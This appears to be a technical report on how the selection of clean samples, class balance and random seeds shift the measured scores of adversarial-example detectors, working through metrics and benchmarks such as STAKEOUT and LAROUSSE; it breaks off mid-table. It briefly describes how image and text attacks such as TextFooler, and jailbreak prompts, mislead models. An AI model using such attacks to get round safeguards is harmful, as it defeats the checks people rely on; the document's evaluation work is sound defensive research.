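# How the choice of clean samples and random seeds changes the measured performance of adversarial detectors

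## What is an adversarial detector, and how is it scored?

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the classic case, an attacker adds noise to a photograph that is too faint for a person to notice but makes an image classifier return a different label. An adversarial detector is a program that tries to identify such inputs so that the system can reject them. To score a detector, researchers give it a mixture of attacked and ordinary inputs and count its mistakes on each kind. The score can depend heavily on which ordinary inputs they choose. In *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023) repeated their tests with new selections of ordinary inputs and got different results, in some cases very different ones.

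For images the definition of an attack is short. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, start from a clean image $x$ and a classifier $f$. The attacker looks for an altered image $x'$ with

$$\|x'-x\|<\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x')\neq f(x).$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change, which can be measured by the number of altered pixels, the overall length of the change, or the largest change to any single pixel. The fast gradient sign method, one of the older attacks, takes a single step, moving each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the classifier's loss.

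An attacker cannot add faint noise to text, because words are discrete. A reader will usually notice a swapped word or a typo, so the attacker has to preserve the meaning instead of the appearance. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires the model to label the original text correctly and the altered text wrongly, so an attempt that leaves the label unchanged does not count. The pair must also pass a list of constraints that keep the two texts interchangeable. For example, TextFooler, a widely used attack, accepts a rewrite only if a sentence encoder gives the two versions a cosine similarity above 0.5.

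The term becomes broader still when it includes jailbreak prompts, which get a chat model to produce content it would otherwise refuse to produce. The error is then an answer rather than a wrong label. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors of these prompts. In all of these settings, the positives are the adversarial inputs, which the detector should flag. The negatives are clean samples, which are natural, unattacked inputs that it should let through.

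### A score and a threshold

An adversarial detector has two parts: a score $s(x)$, which should be higher for attacked inputs, and a threshold $\tau$. The detector flags $x$ when the score reaches $\tau$. Some detectors, such as LAROUSSE by Colombo and colleagues, instead give higher scores to more regular inputs and flag the low scores. Flipping the sign of the score makes the two conventions the same.

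One simple score is the distance between an input's internal features and those of the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a version for image classifiers that later work keeps returning to. They run the training images through the classifier and record the activations of a late layer, which gives a vector $f(x)$ for each image. They average the vectors of each class $c$ into a class mean $\mu_c$, and estimate one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, for the spread around those means. A new input then gets its distance from the nearest class mean:

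$$s(x)=\min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c).$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. With one feature and one class, it would be the square of the number of standard deviations from the mean. In many dimensions, $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales deviations in the same way, so a deviation counts for more along directions in which the training data hardly vary.

Yoo and colleagues adapted the idea to text. Their language models' features have 768 dimensions, and the estimated covariance matrices had smallest eigenvalues of around $10^{-12}$, so inverting them gave some directions enormous weight. To fix this, their detector first compresses the features to 100 dimensions and then excludes outlying training samples from the estimate.

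A distance like this measures how unusual an input is, and inputs can be unusual without being attacks. A clean review written in odd English can also lie far from every class mean. The number of false alarms therefore depends on whether the tester's clean sample includes such reviews.

### The metrics

Suppose a detector gives ten adversarial inputs the scores

.35 .55 .60 .70 .75 .80 .85 .90 .95 .99

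and ten clean samples the scores

.05 .10 .15 .20 .25 .30 .40 .45 .50 .58

At a threshold of .55, the detector flags nine of the ten adversarial inputs, so its true-positive rate (TPR), the share of adversarial inputs it flags, is 90%. It also flags one of the ten clean samples, the one that scores .58, so its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of clean samples it flags, is 10%.

Lowering the threshold can raise TPR and FPR but never reduce them. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off across all thresholds, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. *Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data* (2015) describes building the curve by plotting a point for every possible threshold and joining neighbouring points with straight lines. The area under the curve (AUROC) is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

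AUROC also has a meaning that needs no curve. It is the probability that a random adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. The proof in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) turns the area into

$$\text{AUROC}=\int f_p(x)\,F_n(x)\,dx,$$

where $f_p$ is the density of the positives' scores and $F_n(x)$ is the share of negatives that score below $x$. In other words, give each adversarial score credit for the fraction of clean scores beneath it, and average the credits. The .35 has six of the ten clean scores beneath it and earns 0.6. The .55 has nine and earns 0.9. The other eight clear every clean score and earn 1.0 each, and the average is 0.95.

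Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial, which is nine out of ten at the threshold of .55. Recall is another name for TPR. The area under the curve of precision against recall, AUPR, is about 0.96 here. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on the proportion of clean and adversarial samples in the test. If we repeat every clean score ten times, the test holds 100 clean samples with the same spread. TPR, FPR and AUROC stay the same, but precision at .55 drops from 90% to 47% (nine out of nineteen). *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) notes that AUROC keeps the same probabilistic meaning at any class balance. Even a random detector's AUPR depends on the share of positives in the test, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts as a drawback of the metric. AUPR figures from two tests are therefore hard to compare unless both tests have the same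 class proportions. AUPR also changes with which class is treated as positive, and Colombo and colleagues report two versions of it.

AUROC and AUPR need no threshold. The remaining two metrics do, and they differ in which class fixes it.

FPR at 90% TPR is the share of clean samples that score at or above the highest threshold that catches 90% of the attacks. Only the adversarial scores determine that threshold. A lower FPR is better. Colombo and colleagues report this metric.

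To measure TPR at a fixed FPR, an evaluator chooses what share of clean inputs the detector may flag, uses the clean scores to set the threshold that gives that share, and then measures the share of attacks that reach the threshold. A higher TPR is better. Yoo and colleagues fix the FPR at 10%; Tehabsim and colleagues use 5% for comparison with earlier work and 1% as the stricter setting. In the example of twenty scores, both procedures can give a threshold of .55, so it is easy to forget that they differ.

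Papers don't always use these metric names in the same way. Lee and colleagues treat clean images as the positive class, so their "TNR at TPR 95%" is the share of abnormal inputs caught when 95% of clean images pass. In this report's terms, that is TPR at 5% FPR, with the threshold set on the clean class. Yoo and colleagues describe TPR as the fraction of true adversarial samples among the predicted ones, which is precision, but we can tell from their results that they computed the ordinary TPR. For TextFooler attacks on the language model BERT, with film reviews from IMDB, they report a TPR of 96.6% at an FPR of 10%, and an F1-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 93.5%. If the test holds equal numbers of both classes, a recall of 96.6% at that FPR gives a precision of 90.6% and an F1 of 93.5%, which matches the reported score.

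### Where clean samples come in

Clean samples affect the result before the test as well as during it. Many detectors need a reference set, the samples they compare an input against to compute its score. For the Mahalanobis distance, this is the training data used to estimate $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma$. A careful evaluation also keeps a separate calibration set of clean samples for choosing the threshold. If $\alpha$ is the tolerated share of false alarms, the threshold is the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of the calibration scores, the value that a share $\alpha$ of them exceeds. During the test, another set of clean samples, the test negatives, is used to count false alarms. Researchers disagree about which natural inputs belong in this set.

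The detector in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) looks for attacked images sent to vision-language models, which take both images and text. For each dataset, it uses separate clean images for each step. It uses 800, along with 100 attacked images, to find the internal features that attacks activate. It uses another 100 to set the threshold at a target FPR of 2%, and a final 100 in the test. The threshold comes from clean data alone because an operator does not know what future attacks will look like. FPR at 90% TPR needs the attacks' scores to set its threshold, so it is a laboratory measure.

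A threshold set for a 2% FPR meets that target on the calibration images by construction. On fresh clean data the rate can be higher or lower, and Tehabsim and colleagues call this the realized FPR. The difference between the target and realized FPR matters most when the reference, calibration and test sets come from different sources. In their tests of a jailbreak detector called MTK, the reference set contains 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. The calibration set is either 200 prompts from a curated collection of instructions or a larger sample of real user prompts, and the test negatives can come from either kind of source. An evaluation with no calibration set has to set the threshold on the test negatives. The FPR then matches its target automatically, and chance differences in which negatives were sampled affect the TPR instead.

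A random-number generator usually picks the samples from the clean pool, which is all the natural inputs that could serve as negatives. The generator starts from a number called a seed, so the same code picks the same samples unless the seed changes. Papers differ in what else the seed controls. In the benchmark by Colombo and colleagues, changing the seed changes the choice of clean samples, whereas in MTK's code one seed fixes the reference bank, the sampled attack prompts and the randomised model that produces the scores.

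### One detector, two draws

Go back to the twenty scores. Keep the detector and the ten attacks, and let a new seed draw the test negatives again. Eight of them score as before. In place of the two samples at .45 and .50 come two that score .56 and .57:

.05 .10 .15 .20 .25 .30 .40 .56 .57 .58

The attacks are the same, so the threshold that catches 90% of them is still .55. Three clean samples now reach it instead of one, so FPR at 90% TPR rises from 10% to 30%. AUROC falls only from 0.95 to 0.93 because it averages over all ten attacks. The attack that scored .55 now has seven clean scores below it instead of nine, which lowers its contribution to that average from 0.9 to 0.7.

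At 10% FPR, only one clean sample may reach the threshold, so the threshold has to rise to .58. The detector then misses the attack that scored .55, and the detection rate (TPR) drops from 90% to 80%.

| Metric | Class that sets the threshold | First draw | Second draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR at 90% TPR | adversarial | 10% | 30% |
| TPR at 10% FPR | clean | 90% | 80% |
| AUROC | no threshold | 0.95 | 0.93 |
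| AUPR | no threshold | 0.96 | 0.95 |

A test with only ten clean samples is crude, because each false alarm changes the FPR by ten percentage points. Real tests use more clean samples. The vision-language detector had 100 clean test images per dataset, and Tehabsim and colleagues measured false alarms on 500 prompts from real users.

A change in the adversarial samples can produce the same table. If we return to the first clean draw and lower one adversarial score from .55 to .42, the threshold for 90% TPR drops to .42. The clean samples at .45, .50 and .58 are then all above the threshold, and every metric has the same value as in the second draw. If FPR at 90% TPR jumps between two runs whose seeds redraw both classes, a reader cannot tell from the jump alone which class caused it.

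## Which natural examples are used as negatives, and how does each choice shift the result?

A new seed draws different clean samples under the same selection rule, but papers also differ in the rule itself. Some evaluators draw negatives from the whole test set, while others use only inputs the model classifies correctly or the originals of inputs they attacked. Yoo and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers had rarely discussed this choice in detail, and described the two protocols they found most often in the literature.

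### Scenario 1 and Scenario 2

Both protocols start from a labelled test set $X_t$. The evaluator attacks only texts that the model labels correctly, and only successful attacks become positives. The negatives come from different places:

- **Scenario 1.** Draw two subsets of $X_t$ with no text in common, $S_1$ and $S_2$. Attack the correctly classified texts in $S_1$. The negatives come from $S_2$.
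- **Scenario 2.** Draw one subset $S$ of $X_t$. Attack the correctly classified texts in $S$. The negatives come from $S$ as well, so attacked texts appear beside their own originals.

Neither rule removes clean texts that the model gets wrong. The attacks have to start from a correct prediction, but the negatives do not.

Suppose $S$ holds 1,000 IMDB film reviews and the model is BERT, which labels 91.9% of such reviews correctly. TextFooler succeeds on 99% of the 919 correct ones, so Scenario 2 gives about 910 successful attacks and 1,000 clean reviews. TF-adjusted, a version of TextFooler that requires much closer similarity to the original, succeeds on only 11%, which leaves about 100 successful attacks and the same 1,000 clean reviews. In Scenario 1 the evaluator can choose the proportion, and Yoo and colleagues aimed for roughly equal numbers of each.

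They trace Scenario 1 to feature squeezing, a 2018 image detector that compares the model's predictions before and after simplifying the image. The text detectors they cite from 2021 used only Scenario 2. Image detectors from the feature-squeezing period now appear mainly as baselines. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) reruns feature squeezing and the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) reruns local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a 2018 method based on how an input's neighbours are spaced around it. A rerun uses the new paper's clean images, so its negatives may be of a different kind from those behind the original score. The classifier may also differ, which can change the score a lot. In *A Few Large Shifts*, LID's AUROC against fast-gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 images is 0.71 with one classifier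 and 0.93 with another, though the attack strengths also differ somewhat.

Yoo and colleagues tested the same detectors in both scenarios. The table gives the results for their own method, robust density estimation (RDE), with BERT as the model under attack. The BAE attack uses BERT to generate replacement words. AG-News contains news items, and SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews. Each cell gives the Scenario 1 result, then the Scenario 2 result.

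| Texts and attack | Attack success | TPR at 10% FPR (%) | F1 (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 99% | 96.6 → 96.8 | 93.5 → 93.2 | 0.977 → 0.977 |
| IMDB, BAE | 64% | 93.8 → 93.3 | 92.1 → 89.0 | 0.969 → 0.968 |
| IMDB, TF-adjusted | 11% | 98.8 → 98.8 | 95.0 → 73.7 | 0.987 → 0.986 |
| AG-News, TextFooler | 81% | 95.8 → 96.0 | 93.2 → 91.9 | 0.969 → 0.970 |
| AG-News, BAE | 14% | 96.6 → 94.0 | 93.7 → 69.9 | 0.969 → 0.962 |
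| AG-News, TF-adjusted | 5% | 98.2 → 96.6 | 95.4 → 47.4 | 0.975 → 0.966 |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 96% | 66.1 → 66.3 | 75.1 → 74.8 | 0.877 → 0.876 |

TPR and AUROC hardly change, while F1 falls by half in the worst case. The drop in F1 comes from the number of clean texts per attack and doesn't show that detectors perform worse when attacked texts appear alongside their originals.

### Class balance

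Let $\pi$ be the share of attacks in the test. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}.$$

The detector in the example of twenty scores had a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 10% and, on a balanced test, a precision of 90%. If only one input in a hundred is an attack, 10,000 inputs contain 100 attacks and 9,900 clean samples. The detector flags 90 of the attacks and 990 of the clean samples, so its precision is 90 out of 1,080, or about 8%. To raise precision to 50% at the same TPR, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.9%.

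The formula accounts for nearly all of the F1 drop in the AG-News row with TF-adjusted attacks. BERT labels 94.2% of those news items correctly and the attack succeeds on 5% of them, so Scenario 2 has about 21 clean items per attack. With a TPR of 96.6% and an FPR of 10%, precision comes to 31% and F1 to 47.3%. Yoo and colleagues report 47.4%. (For IMDB with the same attack they put the ratio at around one attack to nine clean reviews. Their F1 of 73.7% fits about one to seven better.)

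An F1-score or precision from a balanced test can't show which threshold suits a system that receives few attacks. Yun and colleagues calculate the effect of attack frequency for their image detector, which looks for inconsistencies between the classifier's layers. They count a clean image as handled correctly if the classifier labels it correctly and the detector lets it through, and an attacked image if the detector flags it or the classifier still labels it correctly. Against fast-gradient attacks, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate catches 58% of attacks, and one with a 10% rate catches 95%. When 1% of inputs are attacks, the stricter threshold handles more inputs correctly (91.6% against 84.7%). When half are attacks, the looser one does (90.9% against 81.6%).

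### Pairs of originals and attacks

Class balance aside, pairing has very little effect on the expected results. A detector such as RDE scores each input independently of the others in the test. If $S$ and $S_2$ are both random samples of the same test set, the clean scores have the same distribution in both scenarios, and so do the attack scores. Expected TPR and AUROC are therefore the same.

Pairing each attacked text with its original could still affect how much a result varies between draws. An oddly worded review probably gets a fairly suspicious score both before and after an attack. The attacked version's high score raises AUROC and the original's lowers it, so the two effects partly cancel. Other things equal, results from a paired test should therefore vary slightly less. This reasoning is based on how AUROC works, and nobody tested it separately.

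The average effect is small across the measurements. The differences in TPR are larger where successful attacks are scarce, but some are increases and others are decreases. On AG-News with TF-adjusted attacks, a baseline adapted from Lee and colleagues falls from 71.0% to 64.0% with BERT, while a baseline that scores texts by their improbability under a language model rises from 31.8% to 36.2% with RoBERTa. The AG-News test set has 7,600 items, so at that success rate it yields only about 360 successful attacks on BERT. With three repetitions on so few attacks, these differences don't establish that pairing had an effect.

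Pairing is riskier when a detector learns from labelled examples of both classes. If a text's original is in the training half and its attacked version is in the test half, the detector may recognise the text instead of the attack. Lee and colleagues' full method trains on attacked samples in a final step that combines its distance scores. Yoo and colleagues left that step out because they assumed a defender has no attacked samples.

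*Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* (2022) uses a third rule, which never includes both a text and its attacked version. It takes the attacked texts that Yoo and colleagues released, keeps those that fooled the classifier, and splits them into two equal groups. The attacked versions in one group are the positives, and the originals of the other group are the negatives. If that gives too few negatives, the originals of failed attacks are added.

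That rule also restricts which texts supply the negatives. The model must have labelled each text correctly and, unless the evaluator has to top up the sample, an attack must have changed the model's prediction. These two filters should push the score in opposite directions.

### Leaving out misclassified inputs

Using only correctly classified clean texts as negatives should make a detector look better. Misclassified clean texts resemble successful attacks in that the model gives both the wrong label. RDE, for example, measures how typical an input is of the class that the model *predicts*. It therefore compares a negative review with positive reviews whenever BERT classifies it as positive, whether or not an attacker altered the review to cause the error.

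For images, we can estimate the size of this effect from figures that Yun and colleagues report for another purpose. Their classifier labels 92.49% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. When the detector is set to flag 5% of clean images, 88.70% of clean images are both labelled correctly and let through. The difference of 3.79 points is the share of clean images that are labelled correctly but flagged, which is about 4% of the correctly classified images. The other 1.21 points of false alarms come from the 7.51% of images that the classifier gets wrong, so the detector flags about 16% of the misclassified images. At a 10% FPR, the same calculation gives about 8% of correctly classified images and 30% of misclassified ones.

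Misclassified clean images are about four times as likely as correctly classified ones to set off this detector, assuming that the threshold flagged very nearly 5% of the test images. The detector's design probably explains part of this difference, because the weight on one half of its score grows with the classifier's uncertainty, and classifiers tend to be less certain about the images they get wrong. An evaluator who removed the misclassified images and kept the threshold would report an FPR of about 4% instead of 5%. One who removed them but fixed the FPR at 5% could lower the threshold a little and catch more attacks, though in neither case would the detector itself have improved.

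For text, the published AUROC limits how strong the effect can be. Misclassified reviews make up about 8% of the IMDB negatives. If they had the same score distribution as attacks, an attack would outrank one of them only half the time, and AUROC could be no higher than $0.919+0.081\times0.5\approx0.96$, even if the detector ranked every other pair correctly. RDE reaches 0.977 against TextFooler, so by the same arithmetic it must score attacks above misclassified reviews in at least 70% of comparisons. Many of those reviews could still cause false alarms.

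A deployed system cannot remove misclassified natural inputs, because it cannot identify which of its predictions are wrong. An FPR measured only on correctly classified samples is therefore probably too low.

### Using only originals that an attack could flip

Word-level attacks usually stop as soon as the predicted label changes, so most attacked texts end up close to the model's decision boundary, where its prediction switches between classes. Texts that start near the boundary are also easier to push across it. Negatives taken only from successfully attacked originals should therefore include more borderline texts, and a detector that reacts to borderline texts should produce more false alarms on these negatives.

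The effect of restricting the negatives to reviews that the attack flips depends on the attack. TextFooler flips 99% of the IMDB reviews that BERT classifies correctly, so this rule removes almost nothing beyond the misclassified reviews. TF-adjusted flips 11%, so the rule would keep only the most fragile ninth of the correctly classified reviews and make the negatives harder. This is a prediction, because none of the results above isolates this choice.

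An experiment by Yoo and colleagues suggests that RDE relies partly on attacked texts being close to the model's decision boundary. They let the TextFooler attack continue past the boundary until the model gave the wrong label a probability above 90%. On IMDB with BERT, RDE's AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.947 against this stronger attack, while the improbability baseline's rose from 0.769 to 0.790. If RDE does rely on closeness to the boundary, it should also tend to flag clean texts that lie there.

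### What to do with failed attacks

Both scenarios discard attack attempts that leave the predicted label unchanged. These texts fit neither class well, because the attack altered them but the model still classifies them correctly.

Yoo and colleagues also tried keeping failed attempts and counting them as positives. They argue that these texts can still do harm, for instance when an attacker's text ends up among the reviews a company collects to measure customer opinion. Their AUROC chart shows little change for TextFooler and PWWS, an attack that swaps in synonyms, which they attribute to success rates near 100%. The rates are that high on IMDB (99% and 97%), but on AG-News they are 81% and 57%. For BAE and TF-adjusted, performance fell drastically.

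The success rates show why a drastic fall is possible. With TF-adjusted on IMDB, 89 of every 100 attempts fail. If the detector could not tell failed attempts from clean reviews at all, AUROC would be

$$0.11\times0.987+0.89\times0.5\approx0.55,$$

which is hardly better than guessing, from a detector that scores 0.987 on the successful attempts. The real figure should be higher wherever failed attempts carry traces of the attack. Some carry none: Yoo and colleagues note that certain failed attempts are nearly identical to clean samples. They warn that a low detection rate in this setting doesn't by itself mean that an attack is crafty.

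An evaluator could also count failed attempts as negatives because the model handled them correctly. A detector that responds to signs of tampering would then score lower because of more false alarms rather than more missed detections. Leaving failed attempts out gives the highest score, whether they would otherwise count as positives or negatives.

### Noisy and corrupted images

Many clean images contain noise, for example from compression or deliberate brightening. *Discerning the Chaos* (2024) observes that almost all detection techniques separate only unattacked images from attacked ones. A detector tested only on that distinction can do well by responding to any disturbance, whether or not an attacker caused it.

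Adding noisy images to the negatives should lower a detector's measured performance. To measure this effect, Yun and colleagues set thresholds on clean CIFAR-10 images, added random noise to held-out images, and counted false alarms. The noise levels are fractions of the full range of pixel values.

| Noise level | FPR at the 1% threshold | FPR at the 5% threshold | FPR at the 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
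| 4/255 | 0.93% | 4.77% | 46.26% |
| 8/255 | 1.05% | 4.46% | 41.15% |
| 32/255 | 12.38% | 17.51% | 57.85% |

Weak noise doesn't increase false alarms here, but strong noise more than triples them at the 5% threshold and multiplies them by twelve at the 1% threshold. If half the negatives in a test carried noise of 32/255, the detector's false positive rate at the 5% threshold would be about 11%. If the threshold were set on those mixed negatives instead, the detector would miss more attacks.

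Noise of 8/255 unexpectedly reduces false alarms, from 50% to 41% at the loosest threshold. This may be because Yun and colleagues kept only the noisy images for which the classifier's prediction stayed the same. Noise is most likely to change the prediction for borderline images, which this detector also tends to flag, so dropping them leaves an easier set of negatives. If this explanation is right, the false-alarm rates at every noise level, including the 17.51%, are lower than they would be on all noisy images.

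In a further test of the same detector, mild changes in brightness and contrast kept the FPR close to its target, while severe pixelation and Gaussian noise pushed the FPR above it.

An evaluator must first decide which corruptions are benign. Kaul and colleagues treat Gaussian blur as an attack. Their detector compares an image's neighbours in the classifier's feature space before and after rounding each pixel value to a nearby prime number. Its accuracy exceeds 95% for twelve of thirteen attacks but is 85.7% for blur. Blurring distorts both sets of neighbours similarly, leaving less mismatch to detect.

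If the blur test had equal numbers of clean and blurred images, an accuracy of 85.7% means that the detector flagged at least 71% of the blurred ones, even if it made no mistakes on the clean ones. The test counts those detections as successes because it treats the blur as a deliberate attack. If the same images had come from a badly focused camera, the evaluator would have to count each of those detections as a false alarm.

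### Short and unusual inputs

A short text contains less evidence for a detector to use, and one rare word makes up more of it, so short negatives should be harder to tell from attacks. Consistent with this, RDE's benchmark detection rate against TextFooler drops from 96.6% on IMDB reviews (median length 161 words) to 66.1% on SST-2 (median 16 words). Yoo and colleagues suggest sentence length as a possible cause.

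The comparison cannot separate the effect of short negatives from that of short positives, since both change with the dataset. Detection also doesn't decline steadily as texts get shorter. AG-News items have a median of 44 words, about a quarter of the IMDB median, and RDE still catches 95.8% of the attacks on them. Length may matter only for very short texts, or SST-2 may be difficult for some other reason. A direct test would keep the attacks fixed and swap long clean texts for short ones.

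Different detectors will raise false alarms on different kinds of unusual wording. One baseline in the benchmark treats rare words as a sign of attack, because attackers often replace common words with uncommon synonyms. It would be likely to flag clean texts full of product names or medical terms. The improbability baseline would have more trouble with slang and broken grammar. These expectations are again inferred from how the detectors work, and the size of the effects is not measured here.

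In *CausAdv* (2024), the same detection method wrongly flagged 10.14% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 29.82% of clean ImageNet images (1,789 of 6,000). *CausAdv* attributes the gap to differences between the datasets. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small, simple images, while ImageNet has a thousand classes and more variation within each. A false-positive rate measured on an easy collection can be far too low for a harder one, even when the method is unchanged.

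### Tests without any clean samples

If a test contains no clean samples, a detector that flags everything gets a perfect score. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, argue that AmI ("Attacks Meet Interpretability"), a 2018 detector for face-recognition models, was tested only on adversarial examples. This criticism may be too broad, since the abstract of the 2018 paper gives a false-positive rate on benign inputs. Their experiments are still useful because they show what testing only on attacks would miss.

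AmI finds the neurons in the model that respond to features people can name, such as eyes and noses. It strengthens those neurons, weakens the others, and flags an image if the model's prediction changes. Lowering a setting called $\beta$ makes the strengthening greater. With the default of 60, Ma and Ye detected 19% and 40% of the images in two tests with adversarial patches, where the 2018 paper had reported 97% and 98%. They matched the reported figures by lowering $\beta$ to 8, but needed values between 12 and 19 for the other attacks.

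They then ran AmI on images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that alters the prediction. The results for two values of $\beta$ were:

| | $\beta=60$ | $\beta=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among images that fooled the model | 10 of 13 | 1,320 of 1,320 |
| Flagged, among images the model still got right | 10 of 4,251 | 4,948 of 5,385 |

Changing $\beta$ from the default to 5 raises the detection rate from 77% to 100% (top row), but it also raises the share of correctly classified images that are flagged from 0.2% to 92% (bottom row). The top row alone would make $\beta=5$ look like the better setting.

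The images in the bottom row are failed attacks, produced by the same procedure as the images in the top row. Ma and Ye count them as benign because they call an input benign whenever the model's prediction is right. Yoo and colleagues counted failed attacks as positives in their own trial. The 92% is therefore a false-positive rate only under Ma and Ye's definition, and the rate on untouched photographs could be different.

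## How far did results move between seeds in a benchmark of text attacks?

A result depends on which clean samples the seed draws, even when the rule for choosing them stays the same. Colombo and colleagues tested text detectors with ten seeds for each attack and dataset. On IMDB film reviews, the false-positive rate at a 90% true-positive rate varied by over 30 points between seeds for two of the attacks. They attribute this to the choice of clean samples. That is plausible, but other things in their experiment also changed, and readers cannot isolate the effect of the seed from the published averages.

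### The STAKEOUT benchmark

STAKEOUT, the benchmark by Colombo and colleagues, extends the one by Yoo and colleagues from four attacks to nine. It uses three of the same datasets (IMDB, AG-News and SST-2) and two classifiers, one built on BERT and one on RoBERTa, a later model with the same basic design. Eight of the attacks come from TextAttack, an open-source library, and the ninth is TF-adjusted. Colombo and colleagues tried other attacks but dropped them because they rarely fooled the classifiers or kept crashing.

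These attacks are slow to create because each takes about 800 tries on average. A shared benchmark saves other researchers from repeating the work.

Colombo and colleagues built their tests following Scenario 1, in which the attacked texts and the clean texts come from separate parts of the test set. They don't report the ratio of clean to adversarial samples or the number of texts in each test.

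### How LAROUSSE scores a text

LAROUSSE, the detector introduced with the benchmark, measures how central a text is among the training texts of the class that the classifier predicted. It uses half-space mass, a measure that Chen, Ting and colleagues proposed in *Half-space mass* (2015) for finding anomalies in data. If these training texts are a cloud of points and a random flat plane cuts the cloud in two, a new point near the middle will usually be on the side with more training points, while a point at the edge will often be on the side with fewer. The half-space mass of a point is the average share of training points on its side over many random cuts.

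LAROUSSE makes 10,000 cuts for each class. For each one, it

1. picks 32 training texts of that class at random and takes their feature vectors from the classifier's last layer;
2. picks a random direction and projects the 32 vectors onto it, which turns each vector into a single number;
3. picks a cut point at random from the middle half of the range of those numbers;
4. records the share of the 32 texts on each side of the cut.

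The score of a new text with feature vector $z$ is then

$$s(z)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k(z),\qquad K=10{,}000,$$

where $m_k(z)$ is the share recorded for the side of cut $k$ on which $z$ falls. Suppose the 32 projected numbers run from 0 to 8. The cut point must then lie between 2 and 6. If it lands on 3, with 8 training texts below it and 24 above, a new text at 5 gets 24/32 = 0.75 from this cut and a new text at 1 gets 0.25. LAROUSSE flags texts with low scores.

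This method needs no covariance matrix, so it avoids the unstable inversion that caused problems for the Mahalanobis distance on text. The score also changes in small jumps, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. *A Halfspace-Mass Depth-Based Method for Adversarial Attack Detection* applies the same measure to images.

Chen and colleagues originally recommended drawing the cut point from at least the full range of the projected sample, but LAROUSSE draws it from only the middle half. Along any one direction, it therefore treats a text just outside the middle half the same as one far beyond it. Colombo and colleagues used the same settings throughout because, they say, the measure isn't very sensitive to them.

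Colombo and colleagues compared LAROUSSE with two baselines. The first was the Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the predicted class, and the second was the improbability of the text under GPT-2, an older language model. They credit the first baseline to Yoo and colleagues, but the formula they print uses the ordinary mean and covariance, without the compression and outlier removal that made RDE work well. The printed formula is closer to the weaker detector that Yoo and colleagues adapted from Lee and colleagues.

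### The averages

Colombo and colleagues ran LAROUSSE and the Mahalanobis baseline on two kinds of features, the last layer's output and the logits (the classifier's raw scores for each class). The table gives averages in percent over all attacks, datasets and seeds. FPR is the false positive rate at 90% TPR.

| Detector | Features | AUROC, BERT | FPR, BERT | FPR, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | none | 76.1 ± 9.1 | 58.4 ± 19.1 | 56.0 ± 20.4 |
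| Mahalanobis | last layer | 88.8 ± 6.3 | 49.7 ± 25.4 | 44.1 ± 22.9 |
| Mahalanobis | logits | 90.1 ± 7.8 | 32.3 ± 23.9 | 31.9 ± 23.6 |
| LAROUSSE | last layer | 92.0 ± 5.0 | 32.1 ± 24.1 | 29.0 ± 21.7 |
| LAROUSSE | logits | 91.9 ± 5.1 | 35.8 ± 23.2 | 32.1 ± 23.5 |

LAROUSSE has the best averages with both classifiers, but when its threshold is set to catch 90% of attacks on BERT, it also flags nearly a third of clean texts. That false positive rate (FPR) is only 0.2 points lower than that of the Mahalanobis distance on logits. On AG-News, the Mahalanobis distance on logits does better, with an FPR of 23.9% against LAROUSSE's 39.8%.

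Colombo and colleagues say each average covers 270 measurements, from ten seeds, three datasets and nine attacks. But they also note that one attack, IG, failed on IMDB, which leaves 26 combinations of attack and dataset, or 260 measurements.

The published figures for GPT-2 match the smaller count. Its average FPRs for the nine attacks on BERT have a mean of 58.2% if every attack is weighted equally. Weighting IG by two datasets and the other attacks by three gives 58.4%, the published figure. The same weighting changes the AUROC from 76.3 to the published 76.1. The averages therefore seem to leave out the failed attack, and only the stated count seems to be wrong.

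LAROUSSE's figures don't match as closely. Across the nine attacks on BERT, the weighted mean of its AUROCs is within 0.1 points of the published 92.0, but the weighted mean of its FPRs is 36.4%, over four points above the published 32.1%. Colombo and colleagues don't explain the difference, which could be due to a misprint or a different selection of runs. If the higher figure is right, the Mahalanobis distance on logits has a lower FPR on BERT than LAROUSSE does.

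### What the ± values measure

The ± in LAROUSSE's FPR of "32.1 ± 24.1" covers all the measurements behind the average, including those from different attacks and datasets, so it doesn't measure how much the FPR changes between the test's ten seeds. For example, if a benchmark had two attacks, and the FPR were 8% for one on every seed and 56% for the other on every seed, the result would be 32 ± 24 even though the seed had no effect.

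LAROUSSE's results on BERT for each attack show how much of the spread comes from this cause. The attacks PRU and KUL are named after Pruthi and Kuleshov, who led the papers that introduced them.

| Attack | How it alters the text | LAROUSSE's FPR (%) |
|---|---|---|
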